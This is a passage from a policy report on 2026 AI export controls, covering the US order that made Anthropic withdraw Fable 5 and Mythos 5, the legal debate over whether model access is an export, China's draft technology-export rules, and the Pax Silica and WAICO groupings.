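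Commerce has gone some way towards this. On-demand consortia need only the layers that a particular deal calls for, so a country could buy American chips and security through the programme and get its applications at home. That would reduce commercial lock-in, since replacing one layer at a time is far easier than replacing a whole system. It would reduce political control much less, because a package of two American layers is subject to the same export law as a package of five and would probably include the chips.

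Two other proposals address governments' concerns about sovereignty. Locating the data centre inside the country gives local courts a claim to jurisdiction over it. Confidential computing, a hardware technique that keeps data encrypted while the chip processes it, makes it much harder for the operator to read what a customer is doing. Together, these measures would address much of the fear of surveillance, but neither prevents an operator from switching the service off. IFP also suggests giving buyers tools to test American models themselves, which would help them choose a suitable model but would not protect their access to it.

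A guarantee of continued supply would address that problem, and Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their strategy for countries without frontier developers. Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal contains no such guarantee. It details what Qatar must do to keep its chips secure, and it commits Washington to authorise "up to" 300,000 chips, with no minimum.

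## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had used export law for years to stop shipments of chips, but until June 2026 had never used it to stop foreigners from using an AI model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down that evening for all users, including Americans, and most customers did not get them back until July.

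### From the letter to the return of access

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, to find and fix software weaknesses under the Project Glasswing scheme. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and had worked with officials to reduce the risks.

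The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, and HSF Kramer reports that it gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of this concern. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. It did not affect the company's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

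On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at over 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. A French engineer at an American utility named in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

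Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the behaviour officials objected to, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still "coordinating" with officials over which of them could have it.

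### How the order worked in law

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before publishing a wider rule. Such letters can take effect immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve is-informed letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that they did not review the June letter.

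Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for the letter, which applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

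The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under this rule, an American company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil is exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, for example, counts as an export to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

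The rule was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality or residence status in real time. Blocking internet traffic from abroad would have been fairly easy, but it would not have cut off foreigners in the United States. To comply with the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check everyone who used the models, including people who reached them through another company's software. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

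If Anthropic learns to sort its users by nationality, a future US order could cut off only foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that since the withdrawal, the company has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. In June, foreign customers had some accidental protection because American businesses lost the same service and wanted it back.

### Whether answering a foreign user is an export

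Someone in Lagos who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, but not the weights or the source code. Reddie describes this as access to a capability crossing the border, rather than possession of a technology. Export law developed to control possession, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers access.

BIS's earlier statements count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the agency held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of the technology behind it, and that potential access is not a release either. Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. A pending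 bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant that power, and Mayer Brown reasons that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, selling access starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the machine-readable version. The comparison helps Anthropic only if distillation also takes great effort, but Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models by querying them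 systematically.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that Washington could instead treat each answer as controlled technology when it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the models might help someone build. Washington could also turn to sanctions law, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. That basis is even weaker, according to the Harvard Law Review, partly because the sanctions statute protects the exchange of informational materials.

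Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the matter. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also get faster results that way. Negotiating may be good for a supplier, but its foreign customers have to wait on talks in which they have no part. It also leaves the government free to use its legal theory again. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of that theory could require licences for many American AI services that foreigners use over the internet. A narrow reading would cover only models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

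### Who lost access, and what their contracts offered

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They reached it through the company's own website, programming tools and API, or through the American clouds Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. All of these routes closed. A bank in Madrid that bought Fable 5 through Amazon and kept a spare account with Google, for example, would have lost both, because the order applied to the model, whoever sold it. Using several clouds protects a customer against a fault or price rise at one of them, but not against the loss of a model that they all get from the same developer.

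Woodward and Rogoyski found that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Technology contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops a service because the law requires it to. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. Better terms could get a customer a refund or help moving to another model, but could not oblige an American company to defy its government.

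The immediate damage was probably modest for most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few could have built much around it, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Legion, however, alleges that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business. A similar order would do far more harm to a ministry that had spent two years fitting its systems to one model, especially if the order also covered older versions.

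Mythos 5 mattered to fewer organisations, but they were using it for cyber defence. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in software. The June letter did not name the preview, but it blocked the move to Mythos 5. The European Commission had no access to Mythos under Project Glasswing and was still trying to get it from Anthropic on 1 July. In the meantime, it could use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. A second American supplier was useful while Washington's order named only one company.

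### How allied governments reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the order. Euronews (2026) wrote that they arrived with "a bad aftertaste". President Emmanuel Macron used the meeting to seek a way around the ban, and discussed the options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), the talks explored deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". These could be countries or companies, according to Stargardter's Reuters report *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

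Macron also argued that wider access was in Washington's commercial interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models, and she praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. In public, European leaders asked to be on the list of approved users and did not dispute that Washington should keep such a list. That was realistic, because they had no comparable models to offer or withhold.

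Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported for a South Korean broadcaster that allies which had relied heavily on American AI now saw an urgent need to develop their own. The order made no exception for the United Arab Emirates, which had already changed its relations with China to get American chips. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The same article reports that the EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica in the last week of June, while the restrictions still applied to them.

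President Trump told Axios that the problem was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and he blamed Europe's own economic choices for its position. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's administration, points out an inconsistency between the administration's willingness to export advanced AI chips to China and an order that kept the British from using American models.

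### An emergency measure, or a power without rules

Officials present the episode as a response to a specific danger. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. The order's scope and timing partly support this account. It covered only two of Anthropic's models, and officials eased it after two weeks and ended it once the company had changed its safeguards. Governments often have to act on a suspected danger before they can measure it. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so it had little reason to be surprised that officials took the warning seriously. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a clear and fair process set out in law.

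The evidence for the danger is weaker. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in the report that prompted the order. These included some of its own much less capable models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in these findings, and the government may have had unpublished evidence. But if the findings are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. An analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the ban was irrelevant to the real risks and that the doubts it raised about American reliability are justified.

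Critics are more concerned about the government's power to order a withdrawal than about this particular order. In an essay for Lawfare, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein argues that Washington has enormous power to treat frontier models as national security assets but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his case. Foreign buyers had no published test from which to predict the order, no exemption for allies to appeal to, and no date for the service's return. This is true even if officials judged the danger correctly. The government's account explains why this shutdown was short, but it gives buyers no way to estimate how long the next one would last.

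Some critics also argue that the order drives customers to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, cite several responses within days. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and advertised its borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

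These examples show competitors exploiting the order, not customers leaving because of it. Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before the letter arrived, because training a model takes too long, so only its marketing can have been a response. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic there in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it.

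It is more plausible that the order only gave buyers a new reason to choose Chinese models they were already considering. Buyers also give up less quality by choosing them than they once did. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. These models protect a buyer from a similar cut-off only if the buyer downloads them instead of renting them from a Chinese company.

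### What has applied since, and what allies can rely on

The current review process began ten days before the shutdown. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government can examine certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agree. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The order states that it creates no licensing or approval requirement. But Kessler warned in Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that do not take part. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the process is.

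In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The restriction makes it harder to explain the whole affair as a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

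The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American companies' open-weight models. The exemption matters to foreign buyers because it leaves at least one kind of American model outside the review. Buyers cannot look up which closed models the framework covers or what would lead officials to delay a release. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

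No ally has received a public guarantee of continued access. The G7 discussed trusted partners without announcing a scheme, and the EU's talks with Washington in July were still about how often to meet and at what level. Proposals for binding guarantees come from the countries that would benefit from them. The most concrete offer came from Anthropic, which said before the shutdown that it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It resumed that work in coordination with the US government after the controls ended. Axios notes that Commerce can still withdraw access whenever it sees fit.

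## China's offer abroad and its October 2026 draft export rules

Z.ai advertised its borderless access during the Fable 5 shutdown. By early July 2026 it had attended meetings where China's commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best AI. On 16 October the ministry published draft rules that would require companies to get a licence before transferring the strongest Chinese models to anyone abroad. The draft does not cover online services, so it is almost the opposite of the American order. How much the draft matters to other countries depends on what they get from China, which is mostly models because China has few accelerators to spare.

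### Cheap models, widely copied

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end services, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring further adoption. In March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest following on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with over 100,000 derivatives. Derivatives are versions that someone has adapted or repackaged, so their number is better evidence of use than a download count, though many are little more than compressed copies.

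The Chinese government prefers to cite downloads. On 18 September, Zhang Li, an assistant commerce minister, announced that Chinese models had passed 10 billion cumulative downloads worldwide (Yangcheng Pai, *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*, 2026). That is more than one download for every person alive, but the total must include many repeats, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. It also includes downloads inside China.

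Foreign use of Chinese models differs a lot by type of user. Chinese models hold a 61% share among the top models on OpenRouter, where developers can change models by editing a line of code. Governments have been slower to adopt them, and CNAS found that most of the foreign models governments build on are still American. Chinese models seem to do best where switching is easiest, so some of this use could quickly move elsewhere.

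Chinese developers give models away partly to sell related services. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported in August that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. It says their developers hope to gain market share and then earn money from cloud and support services as other companies build products on the models. Those services need accelerators, and China's offer in accelerators is much weaker than in models.

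### Few chips to export

Huawei had planned to sell its Ascend accelerators worldwide. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had shelved the plan because it could not meet demand in China. That home market is large. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

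Huawei's total output of computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up. The main limit on how many chips Huawei can make is its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese factories are learning to produce this memory, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

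Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its computing power equals about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

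By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the total is equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s. If Qatar used its whole American allowance of 300,000 chips on Nvidia's B300s, which Cottier and Bye rate at 2.5 H100s each, it would import the equivalent of 750,000 H100s, more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

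China lags the United States by less in data centre buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues expect American data centres to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with more than 24 gigawatts in China. The gap in AI computing is wider than the gap in power because these figures cover all data centres and Chinese accelerators do less work per watt.

For about two decades, China's state banks have lent the governments of poorer countries money to buy Huawei telephone networks. Similar loans could pay for a data centre's buildings, power supply and ordinary servers, but not for accelerators that Huawei does not have. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also run cloud services abroad, but American licensing rules limit which chips they can buy or rent for these services. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, describes the American measures of November 2026 as closing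 off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers for training, all at about the same time.

When a Chinese company answers a foreign request through an API, it uses computing that it could have sold at home. A download of an open-weight model costs the company almost nothing, because the user supplies the accelerators. Open-weight models are therefore the part of the offer that China can expand most easily, but the October draft would require licences for them.

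### From the July talks to the draft

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published on 8 July, cites three people familiar with the ministry's meetings. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the state planning agency attended. They discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, closed and open, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources thought any limits might apply only to future models.

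Beijing had already begun to keep AI companies and their technology at home. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology or data. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials also feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

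At a round table in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court later summarised, Chinese lawyers proposed a stricter system than the one that followed. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and the government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them for domestic use.

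Xi Jinping called for more open source in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The October draft rules were its first detailed attempt to do so.

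### What the draft restricts

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October, proposes adding 40 entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Exports of 14 of these technologies would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 restricted, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

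Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, describe further AI entries. These are the main ones:

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
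| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and models that pass a test of size or ability |
| Agents | Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
| Chips | None among the published examples | Design technology for stacked AI chips |

The controls would cover any model trained on "core data" or "important data", the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law, regardless of the model's size. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), other models would be restricted if they met any one of three thresholds: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities that rank in the world's top ten.

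The first threshold is the same number the Biden administration used in its diffusion rule. A Chinese developer can reach it, but only with a lot of computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, all the chips running at Horinger would need about five weeks to reach the threshold.

The parameter test is easier to apply, because a developer knows the size of its model before training starts. It could also cover a model that took much less computing to train, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. The ranking test is the least predictable of the three, because rankings depend on who does the testing and a model in the top ten at release could drop out within a year. The fixed thresholds will restrict more models as developers build bigger ones, unless the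 ministries raise the numbers.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry does not generally control finished goods made with the listed technologies. A foreign government ministry trying to buy Ascend servers would therefore be held up by Huawei's existing orders rather than by the catalogue.

### The registration duty, and whether the rules are final

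The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the licence requirements and prohibitions are still proposals.

Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry's notice covers transferring ownership to someone abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take over the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports that they had started but not completed. They must identify themselves and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

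According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, registered within a week and went ahead with open releases and foreign licences. The notice requires only registration, although ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval. Registration shows officials who is taking what, but the notice states no power to refuse. Yuyuan Tantian says the purpose is to learn about demand before the full rules begin.

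### What stays open

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls would depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Xie and Huang report that the controls would therefore not cover access through APIs, apps, websites or online software, even when the underlying model is restricted. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would also be exempt.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control. Officials say this licence would let the export go ahead as soon as the company reports it. The same treatment would apply to open-source releases of AI technology, chips that Chinese companies have made abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources.

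Technology already in the public domain, through open release or academic papers, would need no licence. The developer of an open-weight model would need an automatic licence to publish it, but the controls would no longer apply once it was public. Officials could therefore block a model's release but could not recall copies afterwards.

Members of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would get "more convenience and support" for exports that serve training, shared technology or joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not explain what this would involve. Open releases already get an automatic licence, so the support would matter most for private transfers, which otherwise need an ordinary licence.

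The American order of June stopped a service that foreign customers were already using, and none of them had a copy of the model to fall back on. The Chinese draft would not affect foreign users who rent a model. It would apply to models that nobody abroad has a copy of yet, so a government that wanted to run the next one on its own servers might have to wait for Beijing's permission.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, suggests that distinguishing API access from sensitive transfers could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains oversight of those transfers. The distinction also leaves foreign users free to choose API access, which is the form Beijing could most easily monitor or shut down. An exemption from the technology catalogue does not guarantee that a service will continue, and the government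 could probably order a Chinese company to close foreign accounts without using the catalogue, so the exemption does not make a Chinese API safer than an American one.

### A 2.8-trillion-parameter model under the draft

If a Chinese company trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on ordinary data, the model would be restricted because it exceeds the 2 trillion threshold, regardless of what its training required or where it ranks. The next step would depend on how the company offered it.

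| Route | Since 16 October | If the draft becomes final | What the foreign user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or app | No registration | No licence | A service that can end |
| Open release | Registration | An automatic licence before release, and no control afterwards | A copy to keep |
| Private licence to a foreign government | Registration, naming the government and the use | An ordinary licence, which officials can refuse | A copy, if Beijing agrees |

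The API route is simple only while the servers are in China. If the company installed the model in São Paulo to speed up service in Brazil, it would be exporting the technology. It could expect an automatic licence for its own cloud there, but would probably need an ordinary licence to install the model with an American or Brazilian operator.

A government that negotiates a private licence would be more exposed than one that uses the public version, because Chinese officials would have a specific transaction with a named recipient to judge. It might still want a private licence to get a model adapted to its language, help from the developer's engineers or early access to a model the company has not published. If the company later published the same model, the government could download it without the licence and adapt it at home, which would involve no export from China.

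If the company had trained the model on "core data", the model would be on the prohibited list, and the company could neither release it openly nor license it privately. Foreign users cannot check what data a developer used, so they could not tell in advance whether the next version of a model they relied on would be available.

### Beijing's reasons, and the risk to users abroad

The ministry's first reason for the controls is misuse. Its spokesperson told Xinhua that AI which writes and alters malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. This explains the prohibition on certain cyber tools well, but it explains less well why a general model should need a licence for having more than 2 trillion parameters, especially if the company may then publish the model worldwide under an automatic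 licence.

China's wish to keep a technological lead better explains the draft rules. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue could stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while they restrict China's own research. The ministry calls the revision routine, says it has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and denies that it targets any country.

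Yuyuan Tantian says that American controls sort countries by sensitivity or political camp, while the thresholds in the Chinese draft are objective and non-discriminatory. The thresholds do apply to models rather than countries. But in the draft China also promises easier terms to members of an organisation it leads, and the registration form includes the destination and the recipient. Beijing could therefore treat countries differently, although it has not yet said that it will.

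In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. She warns that a cut-off could hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutions that depend on these models even more than it would hurt the Chinese AI industry. Before October, a Chinese company could generally publish a model when it chose. Under the draft, publishing a top model would be an export requiring a state licence, and the ministry could end automatic approval without building a new system.

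The early evidence is fairly reassuring. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without apparent trouble, and lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The draft is also milder than the lawyers' proposal in May to keep the most sensitive frontier models in China. But Yuyuan Tantian says the system should let regulators identify and cut off transfers that endanger national security, and calls this a national capability worth building.

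China's shortage of chips probably protects foreign users' access to Chinese models better than the wording of the draft does. As long as Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve users worldwide themselves, they need open releases to win users abroad, and the government has a reason to let them publish. That reason would weaken if Huawei's output grew quickly or if a Chinese model developed cyber abilities that officials considered too dangerous to share. Either change would affect only models released afterward.

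## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and Kazakhstan's membership of both

China's draft export rules would give easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States had launched Pax Silica, its grouping on AI supply chains, seven months earlier. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both, and it did so within three weeks. In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning partner governments not to do the same.

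### What Pax Silica's members sign and receive

Pax Silica began at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. By August 2026, 24 countries and the European Union had signed. The EU joined at a second summit in June 2026, in a group of nine that also included Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that Taiwan takes part without having signed.

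The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, does not mention China, and consists almost entirely of statements of intent. Its signatories hope to work together on every layer of the AI supply chain, from refining minerals to frontier models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". They also say they understand the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology from outside access or control. They come closest to promising supply when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or give any quantity or date. It sets up no secretariat or budget and has no procedure for admitting or expelling members.

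Two days after the summit, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that the declaration contains no new semiconductor policy, since Washington was already using export controls, subsidies and mining agreements to build supply chains among its allies.

In June 2026, a larger group of 35 countries and regions signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The signatories support light regulation, joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres. They also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together, an aim they share with the American AI Exports Program.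 They welcome both open and closed models as long as they are "trusted", and the statement does not bar them from joining other organisations.

Not all 35 signatories of the statement are members of Pax Silica, though some press reports treat them as such. Bahrain signed although Pax Silica had not formally admitted it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

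Members have received little money so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that Washington had spent any of the fund or chosen anyone to build the Panama system. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative's aims but found that it had yet to announce any clear, practical partnerships with industry. He suggested that to be credible it needed signed mineral contracts or work under way on specific projects by its first anniversary.

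Ten of the members, the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They agreed to set up five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the aim as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

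Membership has not protected countries from American export controls. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Britain, Japan and the other members lost access along with everyone else. On 16 November, the Commerce Department put Singapore on a new list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, the day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Export control officials evidently do not treat a signature as proof that a country is a safe destination.

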